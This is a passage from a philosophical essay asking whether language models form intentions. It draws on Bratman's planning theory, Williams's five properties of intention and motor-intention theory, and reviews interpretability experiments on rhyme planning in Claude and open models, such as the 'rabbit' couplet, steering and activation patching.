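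But the comparison is loose. The player knows that he can't hit both targets, whereas two features can be active together even if the model doesn't represent the words as mutually exclusive. The player also keeps trying for both, while Claude may only be considering the words at the line break, as someone might consider two restaurants for dinner, without yet aiming at either.

One objection to Bratman is that the player intends only to hit "one of the two targets", and that this is all he does intentionally. Bratman accepts this description of a player with a single gun who fires towards two neighbouring targets and happens to hit target 1. But in Bratman's own example, the player tracks each target separately and adjusts his aim to what he sees of it.

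So it matters whether the two words influence Claude's line separately. If "rabbit" pushes the line toward a comparison with an animal while "habit" pushes it somewhere else, Claude resembles the player with two games. If both only favour a line that ends with the right sound, Claude resembles the player with one gun, and its target is better described as a rhyme. "Rabbit" affects the word "like", which suggests that "rabbit", at least, guides the line in its own way.

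The aim to rhyme is also a better candidate for an intention than either word. It is consistent, since either word would satisfy it. It poses a problem about means, which is what word to use, and it rules out words that don't rhyme. But the second line is only seven words long, and the model has little else to coordinate while writing it. Bratman defends the consistency demand by arguing that people form future-directed intentions largely for the sake of coordination. That reason hardly applies to a model finishing a couplet, though it may apply to an agent that works on a program for hours and has to make its later changes fit its earlier ones.

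### Does the player intend to hit both?

Hugh McCann (1986, 1991) rejected Bratman's account of the linked game. According to Núñez, McCann holds that trying to do something implies intending to do it. The player tries to hit each target, so he intends to hit each. If he is also reasonable, then rationality does not require people's intentions to be consistent. Niko Kolodny (2008) also thinks that trying implies intending, and holds that even if rationality does require consistency, people need not have a reason to comply. Kirk Ludwig and Frederick Adams agree that trying implies intending but hold that rationality requires consistency, so they need another account of the linked game.

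Bratman considered a similar objection in 1984, that the player has good practical reasons to intend to hit each target even though the intentions conflict. He replied that the player only needs to try to hit each target, and can do so by intending to try. McCann would not accept this, because he thinks someone who tries to hit a target already intends to hit it. They therefore disagree about what trying involves, and agreeing that the player is reasonable doesn't settle that.

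Núñez thinks that McCann's arguments can be resisted, but proposes a weaker demand that people on either side could accept. The usual demand forbids intending two ends that one believes to be incompatible. Núñez's version forbids intending an end if one believes that *intending* it would prevent another end that one also intends. The player isn't sure of his aim, so he doesn't believe that intending to hit target 1 will stop him from hitting target 2, and he may intend both. But if target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it, deciding to hit it would mean deciding not to hit target 2, and it would be irrational to intend both.

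By this standard, a model could intend both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break without being irrational, as long as aiming at one word did not make the other impossible. The two intentions would begin to conflict later, once the wording of the line had made one of the words certain.

If McCann is right, nobody can aim at something without intending it, and Bratman's example fails. But it doesn't follow that planning is enough for intention. Núñez attributes to McCann and Kolodny the view that having a goal means having something as a "settled object of pursuit". A word that a network is merely considering would not be a goal in this sense, so researchers would still have to show that the network had settled on it.

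In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman asks again why people should obey such demands, and traces an early version of the challenge to McCann. He now thinks that the usefulness of planning does not fully explain the force of the demands in a particular case. He adds that they track the conditions under which a planning agent governs itself. This makes the theory harder to apply to a network, because researchers would need some idea of what self-government means for a network, as well as evidence about what its plans do.

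### Hattiangadi and Schoubye on meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions and other attitudes. They deny that language models have these, for reasons that have little to do with commitment, and conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless. On their view, people read meaning into the outputs, as they might if an ant crawling over sand left a trail that looked like a sentence.

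In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she can see the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the baseball bat, but most people would still say that Sita has said something false. They conclude that the meaning of "bat" depends at least partly on what she intends.

They define implicit intentions as connections from internal representations to behaviour, and don't suppose that Sita thinks about her intentions as she speaks. Sita intends to say that the animal is stuck in the window if her thought that it is stuck there explains her words. This standard is much weaker than Bratman's, and planning experiments are directly relevant to it, because an intervention can show that a representation explains an output.

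They argue that models fail even this standard partly because of how text is split into tokens. The tokenizer looks for common strings of characters, which need not be units of meaning, and gives each one a fixed number, so "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the baseball bat. But this is a fact about the input. The model's layers then produce different activations at each position depending on the context, and those activations determine the output. Claude's "rabbit" features were active at a line break, where the input token was not "rabbit", so the model must have more to work with than a fixed number for each token.

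Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second reason is that models learn to predict tokens, so if they intend anything, they intend to predict the missing token. But training for prediction can produce states that do other things. A network that works out a rhyme early can better predict the rest of the line, so training may favour planning even though it rewards only prediction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that fine-tuning, the later training on more specialised data, works in much the same way. Reinforcement learning is different because it rewards a model for whole answers that people or automatic checks rate highly, whether or not anything like them appears in a dataset. Their argument still leaves reasonable doubt about whether a particular state is a forecast or an aim.

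They also point out that the program that runs a language model picks each token partly at random. Sita may have several ways to word her answer, but they all express the same thought, whereas a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question depending on which tokens the program picks.

Randomness alone doesn't rule out an intention. Someone could toss a coin to choose between two equally good bakeries and then be fully committed to the one it picked. Commitment depends on whether anything stays settled from one random choice to the next. Claude had settled on something if it still reaches "rabbit" after different choices for the words in between, but not if any of those choices can lead to a different ending. The inconsistent answers that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe are therefore better evidence against commitment than against planning.

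Even so, the planning evidence does not refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion. It shows that an internal state leads the model to write "rabbit", but not that the model means an animal by it. They point out that a transformer can process proteins or brain scans in the same way as text, and they doubt that its vectors encode what kind of data it is handling. A network trained on protein sequences might plan a later symbol without representing what the symbol stood for. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, think that to refer to things, a model needs at most a "lightweight" intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can or cannot have one. The planning experiments were not designed to settle this dispute, which concerns what a model's representations are about.

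### The objection from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges Bratman's account of how people plan, drawing on reinforcement learning as a theory of choice in cognitive science. In this theory, agents learn the value of actions by comparing what happens with what they expected. In the model-based version, they also learn how likely an action is to lead from one state to another, so they can simulate a series of actions and estimate the outcome before acting.

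Psychologists study this with two-stage tasks, in which the first choice affects which options are likely to be available in the second stage. Suppose choosing A usually leads to options whose rewards have just gone up. An agent that only repeats previously rewarded choices has no reason to switch to A, but one that simulates the second stage does. In such experiments, changing the second-stage rewards, or the probability of reaching them, changes the first choice in the way simulation predicts.

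The critics define planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. They reject Bratman's claim that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, because by their definition planning is a way of deliberating. They also reject his claim that an intention switches people from thinking about ends to thinking about means, because an agent that simulates whole sequences of actions chooses the end and the means together. For example, someone may choose to get a drink and choose how to move their arm to pick it up in the same process.

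Part of this disagreement is about the word "planning". Bratman uses it for working out the details of something one has decided to do, and the critics use it for the calculation behind the decision. Someone may think about flights and hotels while deciding whether to visit Japan, and still have details to work out after deciding to go. The critics are surely right that thinking about means can change people's ends, since the price of the flights may persuade that person to go to Portugal instead. But two-stage tasks involve a short series of choices, and the person doing them can easily think again before each one. These tasks don't test the situations in which Bratman thinks people most need intentions, when there is no time to think everything through again or when other people are relying on them.

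If the critics are right, people who think that intention requires commitment have to give up Bratman's order of events. They could not object that a network chooses its goal and its means in the same computation, as Leela may do when it finds the knight sacrifice and the checkmate together, because people would be doing the same. They can keep the rest of the requirement, because an agent that plans by simulation still has limited time and can benefit from keeping the result rather than starting again at every step. Researchers can then ask whether the result guides the agent's later choices, rules out conflicting ones and survives minor surprises.

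Reinforcement learning has a rough equivalent of commitment in "options", which the critics mention. An option combines many small actions into one larger choice. In the usual definition, it includes a rule for when it ends, and the agent normally follows it until then. Cohen and Levesque similarly define a commitment by the conditions for dropping it.

Leela's policy network keeps nothing from one move to the next, so its lookahead can at most help it choose the current move. A language model's plan can guide later words, but whether the model treats the plan as settled depends on what it does when the text gives it a reason to change the plan.

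## The view that intention comes in degrees and kinds

On this view, intention is a cluster of properties that usually occur together in people but can occur separately in other systems. It is therefore more useful to ask which of these properties a network's states have than whether the network has intentions. For example, someone could accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku steers toward "rabbit" and that nobody has shown it settles on the word, and still decline to say whether it intends to write "rabbit".

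Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, makes the most detailed case for this view in *Intention-like representations in language models?* Williams set out to learn whether the models have intentions and came to doubt that the question has a clear answer, according to the *Iwan Williams* episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

### Williams's five properties

Williams takes five properties from the philosophical literature, without claiming that they define intention.

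- **Directive function.** An intention's job is to bring its content about, as the shopper's list does and the detective's doesn't.
- **Distality.** An intention can concern the distant future. People intend to snap their fingers now, and they intend to retire in thirty years.
- **Abstraction.** An intention can leave a lot open. A dancer may intend an exact series of steps, but someone who intends to find a better-paid job may not know yet what job it will be.
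- **Commitment.** As in Bratman's theory, an intention settles on one of several incompatible options and resists reconsideration.
- **Planning.** An intention calls for means and rules out conflicting intentions, which Williams also takes from Bratman.

The properties depend on each other. People have to plan partly because their intentions are abstract and leave details to be worked out. Distality and abstraction also count toward intention only if the state is directive. A forecast that next summer will be hot is both distal and abstract without being an intention.

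### Function vectors and output features

Williams assesses two kinds of representation against the list. The first is the output feature, which promotes a particular output; Claude's "rabbit" features are examples. The second is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues found by studying how models pick up a task from a few examples. Given "rich, poor, young, old, up", for instance, a model will continue with "down". The researchers identified the attention heads, the units that carry out attention, that contributed most to success at such a task. They averaged each head's output over many examples and summed the averages. When they inserted the vector for opposites while a model was processing the single word "common", the model answered "rare". Other vectors make a model translate into Spanish or name a country's capital.

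Both kinds of representation cause the behaviour they stand for, so they have a directive function in a weak sense. In Wright's stronger sense of function, it also matters why training kept them. A state that makes a model produce opposites may have survived pretraining only because it helped with prediction, whereas other kinds of training reward the text that a model generates. Williams therefore allows that these states may have a directive function in the stronger sense in some models but not in others. A model also processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so a function vector that is active at that stage isn't producing opposites yet and may only represent what kind of text the prompt is.

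The evidence for distality is stronger. Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise Williams's method in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, but they report evidence that both kinds of representation can concern outputs at least ten tokens away. Models may also represent outputs further ahead. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes probes that predict features of a whole response from the model's activations on the prompt, including the response's length, the characters a story will contain and the multiple-choice answer at the end. But the model may not use the information these probes detect.

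Williams also rates both kinds well on abstraction, and the vector for opposites works on many different words. But Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept point in almost unrelated directions when extracted from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. By contrast, a person who has agreed to give opposites intends the same thing whether she writes the word or ticks a box. Opiełka and colleagues also found a second set of vectors that are more stable across formats, so the models may represent the concept abstractly, though not in the vectors Williams assessed.

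The evidence for planning comes mainly from output features, because the research on function vectors didn't examine how representations constrain each other. In the couplet, the need for a rhyme seems to activate "rabbit" as one possible rhyme, and "rabbit" then affects the words that lead up to it.

Both kinds do worst on commitment. "Rabbit" and "habit" are active together and, on Williams's reading, both influence the line, so the model leans toward certain endings without choosing one. Williams adds that random sampling can produce different endings from the same prompt, but, as with the coin toss between bakeries, randomness alone doesn't rule out commitment. Williams suspects that this difference from people is fundamental, because transformers always have many features active at once and a bias toward a good outcome may be all their tasks require. Even so, researchers may find some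 other state that does commit the model to one outcome.

The paper's abstract, on PhilPeople, describes the overall result as mixed.

### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

Human intentions also come in different kinds. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, distinguishes three levels that work together in a single action. Suppose Ana decides on Monday to cook fish soup on Saturday. She now has a distal intention, which is close to Bratman's future-directed intention and leaves most details open. On Saturday she forms a proximal intention, which fits the plan to the pan and onions in front of her and starts the action. Motor intentions then specify her movements, down to how she grips the knife.

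Each level also controls the action differently. If Ana hears that a guest is allergic to fish, her distal intention should lead her to stop. Her proximal intention makes her turn down the heat when the onions start to burn, and her motor intentions correct her grip too quickly for her to think about. Pacherie disagrees here with Bratman, who thinks a future-directed intention gives way to a present-directed one when the time comes to act.

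Motor intentions involve a kind of backward planning. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, note that people grasp a cup differently depending on whether they plan to drink from it or turn it upside down. The later movement shapes the earlier one, much as the planned word "rabbit" shapes the earlier choice of "like".

A planned rhyme word doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels. It is least like a distal intention, which people can form without knowing much about the situation in which they will act. Claude's "rabbit" depends closely on the line it has just read, which ends in "grab it". Its content is more like that of a proximal intention, because it makes a general aim, to write a rhyming couplet, specific to this first line. But proximal intentions work at the speed of conscious perception and thought, and they monitor the action as it unfolds. Nobody has shown that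 the "rabbit" features monitor anything. The rhyme word works most like a motor intention, which is automatic and serves an aim set at a higher level. But motor intentions represent movements in a format suited to carrying them out, and "rabbit" is a word.

If the motor level is the best match, we can ask whether motor intentions are really intentions. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions* (2017), argues that some of them don't meet the requirements for intentions. People should have conscious access to their intentions and be able to combine them with their other attitudes, and otherwise they can't make their intentions consistent with one another. Mylopoulos and Pacherie concede that the term departs somewhat from ordinary usage, but reply that motor intentions meet the demand for consistency indirectly, because higher levels constrain them at the start and correct them when they go wrong. Butterfill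 and Sinigaglia, in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action* (2014), argue that motor representations have their own role in explaining purposive action, and are neither a kind of intention nor merely something that makes action possible.

The reply to Brozzo could excuse the conflict between "rabbit" and "habit", because low-level states needn't be consistent with each other if a higher-level state keeps the action on course. But then the argument for intention depends on that higher-level state, which in Claude's case would have to be some lasting aim to write a rhyming couplet.

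Mylopoulos and Pacherie don't count every motor representation as a motor intention, because the same kind of representation forms when people imagine acting or watch someone else act. It is an intention only when its role is to bring the action about. Williams has a similar worry about function vectors that are active while a model is still reading a prompt. In both cases, what a state represents doesn't settle what role it plays.

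### Planning words in speech

People choose many of their words before they say them, mostly without noticing, and slips of the tongue are one sign of this. In the 1970s the psycholinguist Merrill Garrett studied errors such as "I'm writing a mother to my letter", in which the speaker must have chosen "mother" before reaching its place in the sentence. Whole words often swap between phrases, while single sounds usually swap between neighbouring words. This suggests that speakers choose words further ahead than they work out how to pronounce them.

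Timing experiments suggest the same thing. In the 1990s Mark Smith and Linda Wheeldon asked people to describe pictures moving on a screen. Speakers took longer to begin a sentence like "The dog and the foot move above the kite" than one like "The dog moves above the foot and the kite". The sentences have the same number of words, so the speakers were apparently preparing the first phrase more fully than the rest. Claude's "rabbit" is active seven words before the model writes it, and speakers don't seem to prepare most of their words in detail that far ahead.

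People also have several candidate words active at once when they speak. Someone who says "slickery" has probably blended "slick" and "slippery", and people take longer to name a picture of a dog if the word "cat" is printed across it. So having "rabbit" and "habit" active together does not by itself distinguish Claude from a person who intends to say something. Someone who says "slickery" while warning a friend about the pavement has still settled on giving the warning.

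We don't normally credit people with a separate intention for each word they say. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour, "I left my bike by the gate." If he asks why she told him, she can say she didn't want him to trip over it. If he asks why she said "bike" and not "bicycle", she probably has no answer. She intended to warn him, and choosing the word was part of doing so.

People usually plan their words automatically, but they sometimes choose them deliberately. A lawyer may choose to write "alleged", and a poet may decide that a line has to end in "rabbit" and then look for a way to reach it. The poet can say why she chose the word, keep it while she tries out several lines, and drop it if none of them works. Like the poet, Claude settles on a rhyme before it starts the line. But the experiments show only that its early representation of the word makes the word more likely and shapes the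 line, and automatic planning in ordinary speech does the same.

I therefore think a planned rhyme is better seen as part of carrying out an intention than as an intention itself, if there is an intention to carry out. We can assume there is one in the case of the woman and her neighbour. Claude's intention would have to be a representation of the task, which is closer to a function vector than to an output feature. Williams assesses function vectors and output features separately, but we would learn more about intention from an experiment on how a task representation controls the choice among rhyme words than from a study of either alone.

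### What planning adds to agency

Accounts of minimal agency in machines treat planning as something that adds to agency but isn't required for it. Butlin's (2023) standard for agency is that a system learns to choose outputs for their value in reaching a goal. This doesn't require lookahead, so a chess network that had learned to win entirely by rules of thumb could qualify. Butlin argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment are capable of more, and may reasonably be said to act for reasons. Leela's policy network is a borderline case, because it represents later moves without running an explicit search.

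The philosopher Leonard Dung describes agency as a profile with several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can score high on one and low on another. Leela looks several moves ahead but only chooses chess moves. A coding agent can change files and run programs, whether or not its network represents the later steps in advance. On this account, finding lookahead inside a network raises its score for planning but not for autonomy.

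### Does "intention-like" avoid the question?

Sometimes people need a yes or no answer. If lying requires an intention to deceive, someone who asks whether a chatbot lied will not be satisfied to hear that it had a state resembling that intention in some respects but not others.

Counting properties can also mislead. A person's desire to live by the sea is directive, concerns the distant future and leaves the details open, so it too has three of Williams's five properties. But it is a different state from an intention, mainly because it lacks commitment. Someone who follows Bratman could argue that "rabbit" also lacks commitment, and so is no more a weak intention than a desire is.

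Williams can answer that the "rabbit" features don't match a desire either, because they select the steps that lead to their target, which a desire need not do. If a state has a combination of properties that no familiar human state has, listing the properties is more accurate than picking the nearest familiar word. The list also supports predictions. For example, a state that promotes an outcome without excluding the alternatives will make the outcome more likely, but we can't rely on the model to reach it.

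Work on assertion offers a precedent. Many philosophers think that asserting something requires an intention, for instance to make the listener believe it. In the abstract of a 2024 paper listed on PhilPeople, Williams and Tim Bayne report good arguments both for and against the idea that chatbots assert things. They look at how the capacity to assert develops and propose a category of "proto-assertion" for chatbots. A young child's first remarks make the idea plausible, because a child needn't start asserting on a particular day.

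But the precedent doesn't remove the need for thresholds. Anyone deciding whether a chatbot lied must still say which properties matter for lying, and commitment may matter less there than directive function. The threshold may differ from question to question, and the objection is right that calling a state intention-like only begins to answer any of them.

### Can internal evidence show that a state plays the right roles?

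Williams's method is to list the roles an intention plays and look inside a model for a state that plays them. Friedman and Duede say that research on belief and desire uses the same method, and they cite Goldstein and Levinstein as a leading example. Friedman and Duede object that a state can seem to play the right roles only because researchers have looked at it in too few situations.

Their clearest example is a lawyer who accepts, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance and belief have much the same effects while she prepares the case, but their effects differ when the situation changes, for instance if she has to decide whether to lend the client money. Researchers who use a probe to find a representation of "true" inside a language model likewise can't tell belief from acceptance unless they also vary what is at stake.

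They make a similar objection to Williams's verdict on commitment, drawing on work by the philosopher Sarah Paul. People often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another available. Someone who has settled on a picnic may choose a spot near a café in case it rains, so the fallback affects how she carries out the plan. If "habit" is a fallback of this kind, its influence on the line is compatible with a commitment to "rabbit".

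The original experiment does not rule this out, so Williams's negative verdict is less secure than it looks. But a fallback is used only if something goes wrong, as the café is for the picnicker. If Claude sometimes ended the line with "habit" when "rabbit" still fitted, "habit" would be a rival. Researchers can tell the two apart only by changing the circumstances partway through the line, so the example supports the call for more varied tests.

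Friedman and Duede borrow an analogy from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They want researchers to start by observing how a model's behavior changes with its instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history. In one experiment they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about an issue, their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that researchers can use this result without deciding whether the models believe anything.

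That is useful for predicting a model, but it doesn't answer the question about intention. Behaviour doesn't always answer it either, because a model that forecasts "rabbit" and one that aims at it can write the same line. Ward and colleagues (2024) try to learn more from behaviour by defining intention formally, in terms of the reasons for which an agent makes a decision, and using that definition to infer language models' intentions. Their approach needs situations in which different reasons would lead to different choices.

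Researchers can also check internal and behavioural evidence against each other. Interventions already combine the two to some extent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further with an agent that has to reach a goal on a grid. It compares the agent's moves with the best possible ones as the grid size and number of obstacles change, and also analyses the agent's internal representations. If an agent's representation of the goal stayed the same while its route changed to avoid new obstacles, the two findings together would be better evidence of an aim than either alone.

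## Aim or forecast: the evidence from rhyming verse

When the list and the basket don't match, Anscombe's shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should change his list. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's early representation of "rabbit" could be an aim, like the shopper's list, or a forecast, like the detective's. The two are unusually hard to tell apart in language models because of how the models learn and how people then use them. During pretraining, the model predicts text that someone else has already written, and the training procedure adjusts the model when its predictions are wrong. But when people use the model, a program adds its prediction to the text as the next word, so the predictions determine what the text contains. It is as if a shop assistant packed the basket from the detective's list. If the detective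 wrote "butter" because he expected the shopper to buy some, the assistant would put butter in the basket.

A state can therefore cause what it represents without being an aim. Someone who expects to blush may blush because she expects it, but she doesn't aim to. A shopper who aims to buy butter chooses steps that lead to it, such as walking to the dairy shelf, and looks elsewhere if the shelf is empty. Most of the experiments on verse test whether a model chooses steps in this way. A few also bear on what a model does when its text conflicts with its plan.

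### Decoding a later word

Researchers often start by training a probe to decode a later word from a model's current activations. If the probe succeeds, the model could be either aiming for the word or only forecasting it, because the activations would contain the word in both cases. Success also doesn't show that the model uses the information, since a probe could succeed on an imaginary model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

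Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap in real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a simple story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. Following the method of *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, they trained a probe on the activations at the end of the request to predict which animal the model would choose. With Llama-3 8B, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then paired requests that led to different animals and replaced the last token's activations in one request, at every layer, with those from the other. In every model, the animal from the other request appeared less than 10 per cent of the time, and usually the original animal didn't change.

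The models also had little need to prepare for a particular animal. One wrote about "a small, curious fox", but many other animals are small and curious. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that the choice might depend on several places in the network at once, so changing one token would not reveal it. Even so, they learned almost nothing about what produced the fox from a probe score that looked like foresight.

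Decoding does help show how far ahead a model's information about later text reaches, and in ordinary prose it doesn't reach far. Ma and Rui trained probes on a large general collection of text, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) describes a similar decline over eight tokens of written-out reasoning, with longer foresight only in tasks whose steps follow a regular pattern. The task also matters in *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), where models trained on an artificial grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens, but models trained to find paths held a good deal about later ones.

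Models seem to carry information forward when it helps with the task, as it does in finding a path or writing rhyming verse. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break. A probe at the line break predicted that word far better than their other probes predicted ordinary text at the same distance.

### How Claude reached "rabbit"

Using an attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back to the line break. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, had activated features for rhymes in "eet", "it" and "et", which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the right sound and the right meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

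The researchers then tested which position in the prompt mattered. At each token in turn, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. This affected the last word of the couplet only when they did it at the line break.

A second graph, for the word "like", showed how the target shaped the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted a group of features usually active just before phrases such as "like a". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared and the model wrote that the man's hunger was "a powerful habit". They also had the model write the whole line again, 500 times for each intervention, and found that it changed the line's structure to reach the new ending.

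To test how general this effect was, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after a line about boxes of books that ended in "delight", injecting "rabbit" produced a line about stories that make the pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. The new line made some sense, although "rabbit" doesn't rhyme with "delight". One published example ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as much as the word.

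Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, either their substitute component missed the features or Claude didn't plan. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and say that the choice of cases is undoubtedly biased by what their tools can detect. Still, the experiments show that, at least sometimes, a representation of one word led Claude both to write that word and to choose earlier words that made room for it, whereas a person who expects to blush does nothing comparable.

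### The same couplet on a newer Claude

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested the carrot couplet again on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different tool. They trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in English and the other to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The pair scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original.

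The description of Claude's activation at the line break after "grab it" repeatedly mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two activations to the model at the line break. Claude then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

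The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were muddled, such as one that compared the hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the edit did not give the model a fully coherent alternative plan. They suggest that the plan may matter most in a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost in the rebuilding. They also warn that the descriptions can contain false claims about the text, so the edited lines are better evidence than the description. These lines show that a later and more capable Claude also uses the information it holds at the line break.

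The lines ended in "mouse" and "house" about equally often. Since the edit introduced both words, this fits the earlier picture of Claude having more than one candidate ready. The result does not show which word Claude would have chosen without the edit, or whether it had settled on either.

### Where open models keep the rhyme

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Claude, so they have turned to open models, whose activations anyone can inspect. In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and concluded that implicit planning is a universal mechanism.

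Their method is simple enough to run on many models. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words, such as the words that rhyme with "king" and those that rhyme with "light". For each group, they averaged a model's activations at the end of the line over 85 lines. Subtracting one group's average from another's gave a direction that points from one rhyme to the other. They added this direction to the model's activations at a single token and let the model write the second line as usual.

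In one case, Gemma2 9B had to follow a line ending in "wing" and wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked on every model. In most models, steered lines had the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines had the correct one. But steering at the line break, where Claude's plan was, had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

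Ma and Rui drew a much narrower conclusion from similar results. Gemma-3-27B was the only model in which patching the line break often changed the rhyme. It did so 63 per cent of the time in the best layer. With every layer patched at once, Gemma reached 67 per cent, and no other model exceeded 7 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B, reached 2 per cent. Patching the last word of the first line worked well in nearly all the models, including Llama.

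The researchers also found that Gemma-3-27B moves information about the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. Up to about layer 30, a change at the last word redirects the couplet. After that, a change there does little, and a change at the line break redirects it instead. Five attention heads, which copy information from the last word to the line break, account for about 90 per cent of the effect. They tested only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages could shift with a larger set, but none of the other models came close to this result.

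The two groups mostly agree about what happens inside the models, but they disagree about whether a model can keep a plan at the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues reason that a change at an early position could not predictably alter a later rhyme unless that position held a representation of the plan. I don't think that follows. Suppose a woman reads a letter that asks for a reply in French, and she would have replied in German if the letter had asked for German. This shows that her reply depends on the letter, but not that she began planning it while reading. Steering at "wing" may likewise change only what the model takes the first line to have been, and the model can then look back at the altered word whenever it needs a rhyme.

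A change at the line break is harder to explain in this way because the line break has no sound of its own, so any information about rhyme there must have come from an earlier computation. However, Ma and Rui say that more work is needed to tell whether Gemma-3-27B reads that information in ordinary use, or responds to it only when researchers put something unusual there. Maar and colleagues found that the model still rhymed and planned well when they blocked its attention to only the last word or only the line break, but did badly when they blocked both. So it appears to keep the rhyme in both places and to be able to use either.

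Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran the test on four much smaller models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters), using features as Lindsey and colleagues had. The effect again appeared at only one position, but nearly always at the last token before the rhyme word. Injecting a word there made it the likely next word in two of the seven combinations of model and tool. Random directions also had most of their effect at that position, though the effect was far smaller. The original experiment is therefore evidence of planning because Claude's peak came several words before the rhyme, not because the peak was sharp.

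Jacopin also let the small models write the whole line after a change at the line break. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word appeared as the first word of the line, and the rhyme six words later did not change. Jacopin then copied the model's whole internal state at the line break from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. The method for choosing features favoured those that make a model say a word immediately, so it could have missed a plan held in another form. Copying the whole state avoids that weakness. Jacopin calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation", which seems right, since the experiments tested models of this size and not Claude.

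### Whether the rest of the line prepares for the rhyme

A model that aims at a rhyme should choose earlier words that make the rhyme easier to reach. Maar and colleagues tested this by taking a couplet that a model had written, deleting the first line and the last word of the second, and asking the model to fill in the missing word. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". If the model had prepared for its rhyme, the unfinished line should make a word like "trick" more likely even without the first line.

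All the models restored the right rhyme more often than chance. This is fairly good evidence that the lines lead up to their endings, but shared subject matter could also explain it. A first line about night may produce a second line about darkness, which is quite likely to end in "light" regardless of sound. Steering helps test this explanation because it changes the rhyme while keeping the first line's subject the same. The steered lines favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

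Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same preparation in Qwen-3 models, using 985 first lines on 43 topics, and found little. The largest model they analysed in this way, with 14 billion parameters, produced a full rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. They traced its features and found that the rhyme has little influence on how the model begins the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line ending become active. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the model picks up the sound it needs.

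When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened these features early in the line, the models rhymed more than two words too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they weakened the features, the models rarely rhymed at all. Similarly, a person improvising a couplet might start a sentence, notice that she is running out of room, and check what the line has to rhyme with.

Researchers tested for forward planning by weakening the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthening those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test for backward planning, the researchers compared two unfinished second lines, one that the model had written normally and one that it had written while they steered it toward the new rhyme. They steered the model again and let it complete both. If the steered line had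 prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from there, but it did so equally often from either line.

The steering changed the words in the middle, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling would, but the changes didn't help the line reach the rhyme. This matters for whether the state is an aim, because a state can change behavior without directing it toward a goal. Someone distracted by the thought of cake might take a different route home that brings her no closer to a bakery.

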